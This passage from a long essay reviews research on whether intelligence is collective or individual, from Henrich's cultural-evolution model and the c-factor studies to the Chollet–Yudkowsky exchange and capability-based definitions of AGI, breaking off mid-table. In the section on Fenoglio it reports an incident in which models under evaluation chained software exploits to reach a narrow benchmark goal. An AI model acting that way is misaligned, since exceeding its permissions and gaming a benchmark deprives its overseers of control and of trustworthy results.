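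In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates how much individuals depend on knowledge passed on by their group with cases of European explorers who died where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began to gather and prepare it themselves. They grew weaker even when they had plenty to eat. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Henrich thinks the explorers left out the steps that made it safe. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party found him.

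Henrich chose stories that fit his argument, and because the men were starving, badly prepared nardoo may not have been the only cause of the deaths. King's survival makes this story more persuasive than most, since he had the same background as the two who died and differed from them mainly in having people to help him. But a Yandruwandha cook could prepare nardoo by herself. She didn't have to invent the recipe and may not have known why each step mattered, but once she had learned it, the skill was hers. So although the story is very good evidence that people get their abilities from groups, it gives almost no reason to think that the group, rather than the individual, exercises those abilities.

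Henrich had already proposed a mathematical model of how groups keep or lose such skills, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Each learner in the model tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then someone gets lucky or has a good idea and does better. The average skill then changes from one generation to the next by:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

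Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely the copies vary. The constant 0.577 comes from the assumed shape of the variation. A larger group makes more attempts, so its best attempt is likely to be better, and everyone in the next generation copies that one.

The skill survives if the change is zero or more. If α is five times β, as it might be for a fairly simple craft, the group needs about 83 people to maintain the skill. For a harder craft, with α at seven times β, it needs about 616. If an epidemic reduced a group of 700 to 300, the simple craft would keep improving while the harder one decayed, although nobody had become less intelligent.

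Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to keep up its more difficult skills. Others think the Tasmanians gave up these practices because they had better uses for their time.

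An experiment can at least separate these explanations. In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. All the players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. They then made their own over a series of rounds and could learn from other members of their group. Skills deteriorated less in the larger groups, which were also more likely to keep both skills and more often improved on the original designs.

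Derex and colleagues assigned the group sizes, so unlike archaeologists studying Tasmania, they can say that size caused the difference. However, the same players stayed throughout, so there was no new generation to teach. The experiment also let players easily see who was doing well.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues think this last condition rarely holds outside the laboratory. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), they argue that Henrich's model and a related one link population to complexity only under implausible assumptions. If children learn a craft mainly from their own parents, as they do in many small societies, a brilliant toolmaker on the other side of the island makes little difference. Vaesen and colleagues also argue that the predictions conflict with the archaeological record and with what anthropologists know about recent hunter-gatherers.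 Henrich, Derex and others replied that what matters is how many people are in contact and can learn from each other, which may differ greatly from the size of any one group.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count how many people were in contact with one another 40,000 years ago. Vaesen and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about prehistory, but they don't dispute cumulative culture. Someone who learns her crafts only from her parents depends on earlier generations as much as someone who learns from the best toolmaker in the region.

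### The c factor

The work on culture deals mostly with how groups produce ability. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure ability in the group itself. It used Spearman's method to look for a general factor, called *c*, in teams' scores.

They tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and similar tasks. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its final task was an architectural design problem.

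A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in the first study and 44% in the second, compared with 30–50% for typical tests of individuals. The next factor accounted for only 18% and 20%. Groups with higher scores on the first factor, called *c*, tended to play checkers better (a correlation of 0.52). Surprisingly, *c* was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members. The correlation over both studies was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

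Woolley and colleagues found that other features of a group correlated more strongly with its *c* score. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), apparently because the women did better on the eyes test on average.

These results would support the idea that groups have a general intelligence that isn't simply the sum of what their members bring, but they would not show that groups are more intelligent than individuals. Like *g*, the *c* factor describes differences, in this case between groups. Every group could have done worse than its best member would have done alone without changing the correlations. As in Thomson's simulation, many separate but overlapping skills, here those of teams, could also produce the same leading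 factor.

The study's design also gives reason for some caution about the weak link with members' intelligence. The experimenters assigned people to groups at random. The average score of three random people varies only about 58% as much as individual scores do, and a measure that varies less can predict less. Woolley and colleagues also tested individuals and groups on different tasks.

### Critics and replications

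*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation across tasks. Some correlations between tasks were close to zero or negative. The paper also uses simulations to show how the characteristics of individual members could make a group's scores on different tasks rise and fall together. If three bored people happen to be in the same group, for instance, they will probably do badly at every task, and their scores will suggest low collective intelligence.

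In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that their critics had misread the correlations. They said the data did not support the suggestion that members' effort and abilities had inflated the correlations, but agreed that the measures needed to improve.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that groups differ in general ability but attributed most of the difference to members' own IQs, which accounted for about 80% of it in three studies with 312 people. On this view, a group's *c* mostly reflects its members' combined *g*.

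One team got 2% and another got 80%, so they were probably measuring different things. Bates and Gupta gave groups tasks that closely resemble IQ test items, such as supplying missing letters and completing visual patterns. One able person can often solve these for the whole group, but she has less of an advantage when the group has to agree on a moral judgement or share out a limited budget.

The largest pooled analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), favours Woolley's side. Riedl, Kim and colleagues combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people and found strong support for a general factor. How well members worked together predicted a group's collective intelligence best, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Individual skill therefore mattered more in this analysis than the 2010 paper suggested. Woolley is a co-author, and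 the analysis covers only studies that used her team's tests.

A rival review from the same year, *g versus c*, by Luke Rowe and others, includes work by other laboratories. It covers 19 samples and 1,359 groups, but only 7 of the samples came from researchers unconnected with Woolley. Her team reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. This worrying pattern could mean that the original team's methods favour a single factor, or that the other researchers chose their tasks poorly. *g versus c* criticises one independent study for using only three tests to look for the factor.

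The review found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a later task. This is half the 0.52 that Woolley and colleagues reported for checkers, and nearly all of the 0.26 correlation comes from their own laboratory. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06. But three earlier reviews of group performance had put the figure for IQ at about 0.28, so the low value may be peculiar to these tasks. About four in five of the samples were too small to reliably detect a correlation of this size.

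Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, report an independent test with 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors fitted the scores better than a single *c*. One factor covered vocabulary and the other covered visual patterns, brainstorming and memory, a split that roughly matches Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Neither factor predicted how well the groups planned a survival trip across the moon.

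This is weaker evidence against *c* than it looks. The two-factor model fitted better, but it too fell well short of the usual standards of fit, and 29 groups are very few for choosing between such models. Rowe and colleagues also found no significant link between group scores and members' ability to read emotions, but their correlation was 0.27, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues had found in a much larger sample. The experiment shouldn't count as a second failure either, because Rowe and colleagues collected their data in 2016 and *g versus c* already seems to include it.

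One of their results helps explain the earlier disagreement. Members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on visual patterns, a kind of puzzle also found in IQ tests, but at only 0.24 with the group's total score. The link between individual and group intelligence therefore depends heavily on which tasks the experimenter chooses.

Whether a single factor exists seems to depend on the type of task. Rowe and colleagues discuss a review of 21 experiments in which Graf-Drasch and others found one factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity. Woolley's own team has also moved towards a more complicated model. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed data from the 1,356 groups and found that a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention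 and reasoning fitted best. Psychologists revised Spearman's theory in a similar way after finding that one factor was not enough.

### What individuals contribute

People who reject *c* don't necessarily think that individual intelligence explains group performance. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no single factor in groups that communicated by computer. But in *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?*, an LSE summary for managers, they advise against simply choosing the brightest people for any task that requires agreement. They think the task and the way members communicate matter more.

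The surgeon's case suggests that we can find out what individuals contribute by moving them from one team to another. Ben Weidmann and David Deming did this in *Team Players* (2021). They measured how well people did the tasks alone and used the results to predict how well teams would do. They then randomly assigned each person to several teams in turn. Some people's teams repeatedly did better than predicted, whoever else was in them. These people scored higher than others on the eyes test, but their IQs were no higher. Weidmann and Deming estimate that such social skill improves a team's performance about as much as IQ does.

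Part of what looks like a group's ability may therefore be an ability that individuals carry from group to group. This makes it harder to hold that intelligence resides in the interaction and not in the people, or that an ordinary IQ test, taken alone, measures everything a person contributes.

Evans and colleagues cite the 2010 paper on the *c* factor to support their claim that intelligence fundamentally involves interaction between different perspectives. But Woolley and colleagues took individual general intelligence for granted, calling it "arguably, the most replicated result in all of psychology", and looked for something similar in groups. If their method can reveal a general ability in a team, it can also reveal one in a person, where the evidence is far more extensive. A critic who rejects the method because of Thomson's simulation can't use it as evidence of general ability in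 either groups or individuals.

The human evidence therefore supports some parts of premise 2 better than others. There is strong evidence that people owe most of their distinctive abilities to a culture, and the argument over population size hardly affects this. The evidence that small groups have a general ability of their own is much weaker, because it depends on the choice of tasks and comes mostly from one research team. Nobody in this literature has shown that individuals lack general ability, which a critic would need to show to get from premise 2 to premise 3.

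## 2017–2026: The objection is turned against AGI, and the first replies

Most of the psychologists and anthropologists who studied groups and cultures weren't thinking about machines. In late 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used ideas like theirs against a forecast about AI known as the *intelligence explosion*. In this forecast, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and machines soon far surpass people. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that this can't happen, because no mind achieves much without a civilisation around it.

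Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He had been writing about self-improving machines since the 1990s. The exchange contains early versions of several later arguments about AGI.

### What a brain can do without a culture

Chollet described the brain as one part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He pointed out that children who grow up without human company can't learn language afterwards. Someone born with great potential 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. People with exceptionally high IQs today don't take over the world or solve its outstanding problems. Chollet concluded that a better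 brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

Yudkowsky asked why this argument doesn't also rule out the difference between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is part of a larger system too, and even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it doesn't follow that people can't reach the Moon.

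His point is stronger when the ape and the child grow up in the same surroundings. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months, and she never learned to speak. A culture does little for a brain that can't absorb it. This also fits the experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, in which toddlers learned from a demonstration far better than apes did.

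Yudkowsky thought the cases of children who grow up alone prove less than Chollet believed. The visual cortex doesn't develop well without visual input, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Our ancestors' infants always had light and company, so a brain that needed both was at no disadvantage. A child's need for other people therefore isn't evidence of how much of her intelligence comes from them, and an engineer may find another way to supply whatever they provide.

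On people with high IQs, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, was more sympathetic to Chollet. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone changed history, and mentioned the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis. Yudkowsky answered that people are too alike for us to learn much from comparing them. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so his career does not show what such a brain would do.

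Chollet compared people in different surroundings and found that surroundings matter, while Yudkowsky compared species and found that brains matter. Both can be right, just as a rectangle's area depends on both its sides. A child without any company is like a rectangle with one side of zero. That case shows that brains and surroundings are both necessary, but not how much improving either one would add.

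So Chollet also had to claim that our surroundings, not our brains, now hold us back. Yudkowsky could see no observation that supported this. He imagined AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster and had computers but no new laboratory experiments, and guessed that their field might advance fifty times as fast. If Chollet's claim were true, it would advance at close to its current speed.

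### One agent against a civilisation

Chollet also pointed out that no person has ever designed an AI more intelligent than a person. He accepted that civilisation might eventually do so, with billions of brains and thousands of years of books, tools and mathematics behind it. But he thought a single AI would then be in the same position as a single human, unable to design an AI more intelligent than itself. He did not deny that AGI was possible, but used the collective view of intelligence to argue that machines would contribute to a slow, shared process rather than outpace it.

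Yudkowsky replied that this argument works only if no single agent can ever get much further with a problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. The board game Go is a counterexample. Human masters learn from older masters and from a vast record of past games, and even the most talented person working out the game alone would lose to a low-ranking professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo also started from that record. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any person.

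AlphaGo Zero didn't get its skill from human players, so it is good evidence that a machine can match and surpass a long human tradition without learning from it. Critics can still fairly say that civilisation produced AlphaGo Zero, since people wrote the rules of Go, designed the program and built the computers.

The Go result is weaker evidence about science or medicine. The program could use the rules of Go to determine who had won every game, immediately and with almost no computation. A doctor who tries a new treatment has to wait to see what happens to her patients. Yudkowsky considered whether there was a sharp line between Go and general problem-solving, and saw no good reason to draw one, because civilisation also taught itself without outside help. That is true, but it took thousands of years. Finding out that you are wrong takes more time and effort in science or medicine than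 in Go, which seems a good reason to expect at least slower progress.

He also cited the chess match Kasparov versus the World, in which thousands of people, led by four chess masters, chose their moves together in an online forum. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky's explanation was that speech carries much less information between brains than passes around inside one. A single game can't establish much, and a crowd on a forum is not the best group anyone could assemble. But both sides could draw on the same books and recorded games, so the difference between them must have come from something else.

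Chollet went further and denied that general intelligence exists. He appealed to the *no free lunch theorem*, which states that no method beats chance on average across every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that nobody faces every possible problem. If a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one to each count and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151 in 227, or about two in three. This rule adapts to coins with any bias, so it is more general than one that always answers 73%. A person who can also spot a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails is more general still. None of them would be useful in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but ours is not like that. Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives simpler environments more weight, relies on the same idea.

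Chollet had remarked that believers in an intelligence explosion equate intelligence with what *individual* agents can do. Yudkowsky didn't see what the word "individual" added. If a machine pursues its goals coherently, he wrote, the practical consequences are the same whether it consists of one agent or a hundred. People who define AGI by capability usually answer the individual-mind objection this way.

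Boaz also argued that if engineers could simulate a larger, faster population of average people, they would accelerate scientific discovery even though no member was exceptional. He disagreed with Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace, arguing that scientists use each discovery to make the next ones. So someone can hold that progress is collective and still expect it to become very fast.

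*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence in this sense has not changed much, so most of what separates us from our distant ancestors must be techne. Chollet was largely right about techne, but someone who builds a better individual is trying to improve intelligence, and his argument doesn't show that this is impossible or pointless.

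### Mice, markets and language models

Michael I. Jordan, a statistics and machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Inria in Paris, objects more to the goal of building AGI than to predictions that it will arrive. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he argued that imitating human thought is the wrong aim for a field whose real problems involve large networks of people, data and machines. He gave the example of a prenatal scan that doctors had interpreted using statistics from an older, lower-resolution scanner. A cleverer doctor might have noticed the mismatch, but a better system for tracking where medical data come from would also have revealed it.

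In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) stated the individual-mind objection directly. He complained that developers take human cognition as their baseline and forget that much of our intelligence has social and cultural origins. He regarded real-world intelligence as an economic and social concept as much as a cognitive one.

His best illustration is about mice in a maze with two branches, where the left branch has twice as much food as the right. Suppose a single mouse will find food on the left on two days out of three and on the right on the other day. If it always goes left, it eats on two-thirds of the days. But real mice tend to go left only two-thirds of the time, and people do something similar in comparable tests. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. It looks like a mistake, because the mouse then eats on only five days out of nine (2/3 × 2/3 +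 1/3 × 1/3).

Now suppose thirty mice share twenty meals on the left and ten on the right every day. If they all do what was best for a lone mouse and go left, ten go hungry while ten meals go to waste on the right. If each mouse instead goes left with a probability of two-thirds, about twenty will arrive on the left and ten on the right. The split won't be exact every day, but on average only about two mice will miss a meal.

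Jordan thinks evolution may have produced probability matching for this reason. In a Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he used the example of ducks on a lake and called the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning no duck can gain by changing its habits while the others keep theirs.

The example shows that testing an animal alone can make a sensible habit look stupid. It doesn't show that the intelligence belongs to the group rather than to its members, because the mice don't communicate and each has the whole rule in its own head. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the other mice are part of the environment, and a habit that brings little reward in an empty maze can bring more in a crowded one. This is a reason to test individuals in the company of others, as Vygotsky wanted to do with children.

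A market is a better candidate for an intelligence that none of its members has. Jordan observes that someone who forages for fruit may find none on a given day, but a market gives her a supply she can rely on, and perhaps she can open a pastry shop. Nobody in the market has to understand the whole process that supplies the fruit. Jordan calls markets intelligent because they make decisions, spread value among people and hedge against risk, and says they were intelligent long before computers existed.

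But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it should be possible to say what a market's goals are. Buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones. Jordan himself thinks many online markets serve people badly and need redesigning, so social welfare is evidently his goal for them, not one they already pursue. A market may solve a problem that no trader could solve alone, but that doesn't make it a general problem-solver.

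Jordan also applies the collective view to large language models, arguing that someone who consults a model is indirectly dealing with the huge number of people whose writing went into it. He therefore considers comparing a model to a culture as valid as comparing it to a person, since cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions.

His version of premise 2 is generally modest. He calls human intelligence partly social in origin. In the interview, he said that individuals form abstractions too, and that the useful ones pass into the culture. None of this implies premise 3, that an isolated mind has no general intelligence.

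Jordan's main objection to AGI is practical. He called it "a PR term" that confuses young people and distracts researchers from improving things like healthcare and transport. He dismissed the idea that machine minds could merge and do incalculable things as not worth thinking about, "whether it's even true or not". That may be a reasonable attitude to a research goal, but not to a forecast, because people need to know whether a forecast is true before they can decide whether to prepare for it.

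### Technologies, agents or both

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans developed the comparison with cultures into a general account of what large models are. They called the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see a large model mainly as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated.

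Shalizi, writing on his own website as CRS (2025), explains what makes a technology cultural. Ideas can't pass directly from one mind to another, so they have to take some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Cultural technologies, such as writing, printing and sound recording, change how this happens. He counts language models among them and describes them as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

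The account explains why a model can discuss almost any subject that people have written about, although it has never lived anywhere or done anything. It also helps with Searle's question of who understands Chinese in a room full of rules, because it places the understanding in the people whose knowledge went into the rules. But the contrast between technologies and agents is less sharp than the account requires. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) compares large models with bureaucracies as well as with libraries. Unlike a library, a tax office assesses people, sends them demands and takes them to court, so if a bureaucracy is a social technology, a social technology can act.

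Farrell and Shalizi still think it is a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making. This objection depends largely on the word "self-motivated". Few capability-based definitions of AGI require a machine to choose its own aims, and an official who carries out someone else's policy is still doing cognitive work.

Calling this "retrieval" also assumes the answer to a question that someone could investigate. A search engine returns what somebody put into it, whereas a good student can use what she has read to solve a problem that isn't in any of her books. Which of these a model resembles more depends on how it does with problems that nobody has solved, not on whether it is called a cultural technology, and the answer can change from one model to the next.

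In an August 2025 follow-up, excerpted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell accepted that the models had improved by various measures, but he took comfort that even Sam Altman was beginning to play down AGI. Altman's remarks were a poor guide to what companies would say next, since by September 2026 OpenAI was claiming that AGI might have arrived. They were not a strong argument anyway, because a chief executive's confidence shouldn't matter if the objection is conceptual.

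James Evans also co-wrote the 2026 paper that used the Sumerian scribe as an example. He and his colleagues expect a society in which most minds are not biological. The two papers can be reconciled, because the *Science* article says only that models are not *primarily* agents, and developers began building many more agents out of models in the year between the papers. But readers who took the *Science* article to mean that there are no machine minds will be surprised by the 2026 paper.

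Evans and colleagues argue that human intelligence is collective, and they support this with a history of earlier intelligence explosions. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language then allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions that outlast their members. Evans and colleagues describe language models as the next step, "the cultural ratchet made computationally active", because the models learn from what people have said to one another. In their view, each explosion created a new social unit rather than upgrading the individual brain.

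The first example Evans and colleagues give doesn't fit this pattern. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates in larger groups evolved a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If Dunbar is right, life in groups led to the sort of upgrade that they say did not happen. The later examples fit much better, since people were not born any cleverer after the invention of writing. The whole history suggests that better brains and better societies have each made the other more useful.

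Chollet starts from nearly the same view of intelligence as Evans and colleagues, but their forecasts differ greatly. Chollet thought AI would have no dramatic effect because civilisation had been improving itself all along. Evans and colleagues think an intelligence explosion has already begun, with billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents. Premise 2 doesn't settle which forecast is right, because it is about where intelligence comes from and where it operates, not how fast a mixed society of people and machines might improve.

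### Following a rule

In *Asymmetric Communication*, the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio argues that no amount of progress could make a machine intelligent in the human sense. He draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to argue that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition. On this view, following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which other people can check your answer, correct it and ask you to justify it. Nothing inside an isolated system determines what counts as the right way to continue applying the rule.

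Fenoglio then says that a conversation between a person and a language model is lopsided in three ways: only the person applies standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what follows, and the model's output has no standing until someone takes it up, even if only to reject it. He says this is true at every level of capability, so a better model only makes the imbalance easier to forget. He also thinks AI researchers explain intelligence in the wrong order, because they look for it in a single unit and then link many units together, whereas he thinks understanding and judgement were social from the start.

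This comes closer to premise 3 than anything in Jordan or Farrell, since it makes other people part of what it is to think correctly, not just the source of the ability. But it fails to distinguish the standard from the thing that meets it. A plank has its own length even though a community decides how long a metre is. Similarly, a castaway who learned arithmetic at school will still add correctly with nobody there to check.

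Fenoglio could answer that the castaway still belongs to the practice, because she would have to accept correction if a ship arrived. If so, belonging doesn't require company, and it is less clear why a machine that people correct all day doesn't belong too. He would reply that a machine faces no consequences when it is wrong and that nobody can hold it to what it says. This difference is real today, but he leaves open whether future institutions could change it.

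Fenoglio deliberately makes the test depend on position, so no behaviour could pass it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a security incident in which models under evaluation had combined several software exploits to reach a narrow benchmark goal. Fenoglio describes this as delegated work that ran faster than anyone could supervise it. He holds, probably rightly, that the people who set the goal and the permissions remained responsible. But his theory classifies this incident in the same way as a spelling correction, so it can't help anyone estimate what such systems can do, which is what a capability definition of AGI is about.

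Two of his own comparisons show the difference. He writes that aeroplanes fly without being birds, and that cars took over many of the jobs of horses without having a horse's body. He is right that two things can do the same job without being the same, but aeroplanes do fly, and cars did replace horses on the roads. People who worry that AI will replace human intelligence are usually worried that it will take over what humans do, much as cars took over the work of horses.

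### Who has an ability that others taught

Chollet, Jordan, and Evans and colleagues give good reasons to think that people owe most of their abilities to others. To reach premise 3, a critic also has to show that a person who has learned something from others still doesn't *have* it. Moving the surgeon to another hospital was one way to check this. Another is to compare a person with others who had the same teaching.

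Individual skills often pass both tests, as when the castaway can still add. Kasparov and his thousands of opponents drew on the same chess tradition, and although one game is weak evidence, his whole career suggests that he had something most other students of that tradition did not. He owed the tradition a great deal and might not have stood out in a world without chess, but the skill he developed from it was still his own.

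Over a period as long as three hundred years, a craft has to belong to a group in some sense, because skills die with the people who have them. Henrich's model, in which learners imperfectly copy skilled people, describes how the group keeps or loses the craft. Each of those people can still have the skill during her own lifetime, and someone who compares an AI system with a person is comparing abilities in this individual sense.

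The distinction doesn't settle every case, since not everything a market achieves can be credited to its individual traders. But premise 3 is about general intelligence, and neither these critics nor the researchers who studied human groups show that individuals lack it.

Defenders of AGI can use the same argument for machines. If the abilities a person learned from others count as her own, then the abilities a model learned from other people's writing may count as the model's own. Someone who denies that the model has any ability of its own must give a reason other than where the ability came from, for example that the model fails on new problems.

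Critics also disagree about whether AI is isolated. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, in The Conversation, say that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate or form social bonds. Jordan and Farrell's group say that a model is entirely a collective product. These claims can't both be the reason AGI is misconceived. If a cultural origin is enough to make intelligence collective, an AGI trained on human culture would not be an isolated mind. If it isn't enough, critics can't rely on the long history of language and learning to show that human intelligence is collective.

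Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that this culture is narrow. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but about 80% of online content is in just ten, and only a few hundred are consistently present on the internet. This is a serious complaint about whose knowledge the models contain, but a comparison with individuals favours the model, because most people grow up with one or two languages and the habits of one small part of the world. A model trained on ten languages covers far less than humanity as a whole, but its training is broader than nearly any person's education.

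### Culture as continuing correction

A better answer for critics is that culture is something people do, and that their objection was never about origin. People correct one another, argue, and try new methods when old ones stop working. A model trained on the written results has a copy of the argument as it stood on a certain date. Someone who had memorised every physics book in 1900 would have known a great deal, but their understanding of space and time would have been out of date within five years.

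Jordan comes close to this when he describes social knowledge as fleeting. He told his interviewer that if he walked through Copenhagen, he would pass small markets where the goods, the prices and what he might want all depended on the moment. He doesn't believe anyone could collect enough data to predict all of that. Fenoglio gives the idea a philosophical basis. For him, correctness depends on a practice that people keep going, and nobody can store a practice in a file.

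Jordan's work on AlphaFold provides some evidence. His team wanted to know whether a certain property of proteins was associated with their being active in a cell. There were too few laboratory measurements to tell, so the team used AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins. These gave a very precise estimate that was far from the true value. Jordan suspects that AlphaFold was trained on few proteins of this kind. When his team added a small number of real measurements and adjusted for the error, the estimate's range included the true value. He says they found the same problem in one field after another, and that it matters because scientists mostly ask questions nobody has asked before.

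This result shows why a large stock of past knowledge can mislead someone who works at the edge of that knowledge. The remedy was to collect some fresh measurements and combine them with AlphaFold's predictions using a statistical method. The researchers didn't need to replace AlphaFold with a community of biologists. A machine that could order its own measurements might be able to do both steps itself.

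The critics' answer is therefore strong against a system that learns once and then stops, but much weaker against one that can keep finding its mistakes. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger warn that AI trained on the output of other AI will amplify its own mistakes, as in an echo chamber. But AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and became the strongest Go player in the world, because the rules exposed its mistakes. The danger comes from a lack of correction, whether people or AI produced the training material.

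How much a machine needs people then depends on what can correct its mistakes. The rules are enough in Go, and a program can check proofs in much of mathematics. In biology, a person or machine has to run the experiment. But whether an apology is adequate, a contract fair or a joke funny depends on how people respond, so no system could keep learning to judge such things without dealing with people. Likewise, a human engineer who returned from thirty years alone would still know her mathematics but would be worse at handling office politics.

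On the view of culture as correction, an AI system would have to be able to take part in a process that continues after its training. It would have to accept correction from people and instruments, tell good objections from bad ones, and sometimes correct others. Evans and colleagues expect machines to do this, while Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say there is no evidence that they can. This disagreement is about a capability that a definition of AGI based on fixed tasks with known answers would leave out, because such tasks test only what a system can do before anyone has told it which answers were wrong.

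## 2018–2026: Definitions of AGI by capability

One can define AGI by what a machine must be able to do, without holding a theory of minds. This answers the individual-mind objection only if the definition does not implicitly rely on such a theory. Anyone writing a definition must decide what counts as the system, which humans it must match and who chooses the tasks, and each decision could reintroduce the isolated-mind model. Companies and researchers have made these decisions so differently since 2018 that the objection is a serious problem for some definitions and barely affects others.

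### OpenAI's charter and paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These could be one model, a thousand copies of it or a network of different programs. The word in the definition that comes closest to implying an isolated mind is "autonomous", and Halpin traces AI as a whole to the autonomous individual of liberal philosophy. But a shipping company can also be autonomous, in the sense of running its own affairs, while employing thousands of people and depending on ports, banks and courts.

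OpenAI is vaguer about which humans a system must outperform, which could be the typical worker, the best worker or a whole firm. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, matched the charter's threshold to the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but someone who took "humans" to mean typical workers would put it much lower. Some valuable work, such as building a container ship, can't be done by any one person, so a machine that does it can only be compared with a group, in this case a shipyard.

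Employers and customers in a market, not OpenAI, choose the tasks by paying for some kinds of work and not others. A critic who thinks intelligence is collective can therefore hardly object that the test ignores society.

But a successful AI would change market prices. Suppose an economy consists of ten kinds of work, each worth $10 billion a year, and machines come to outperform people at six of them. Those six make up 60% of the value, so the machines qualify as AGI. Competition then pushes the price of the six down to $1 billion each. The same machines now outperform people at work worth $6 billion out of $46 billion, or 13%, and no longer qualify. To avoid this, an assessor would have to use prices from a fixed date.

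Morris and colleagues also object that much of what people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional insight, may have no clear economic value. They also think that defining AGI by economic value implies that the system must be deployed, when law or custom might prevent people from using a capable machine.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* states a job-based definition in terms of hiring. For an AI to count as AGI, you would have to prefer it to a human for almost any job. In 2026, he thought AI clearly did not meet that standard. Some people reply that the models are intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them. Todd answers that if nobody has built that software, nobody has built AGI, so he assesses the model and its software together. His hiring test resembles moving a surgeon to a new hospital. The employer keeps the same colleagues,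 equipment and customers and asks whether the work goes better with the AI or a human. The test therefore allows either one to depend on other people to any degree.

### Levels and percentiles

Morris and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary for comparing AI systems, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They examined nine earlier accounts of AGI and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge capabilities, not processes, so an AGI needn't think like a person or be conscious. They also want AGI to be measured on tasks that people value. They don't require a body, but they do require *metacognitive* abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

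They grade each system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
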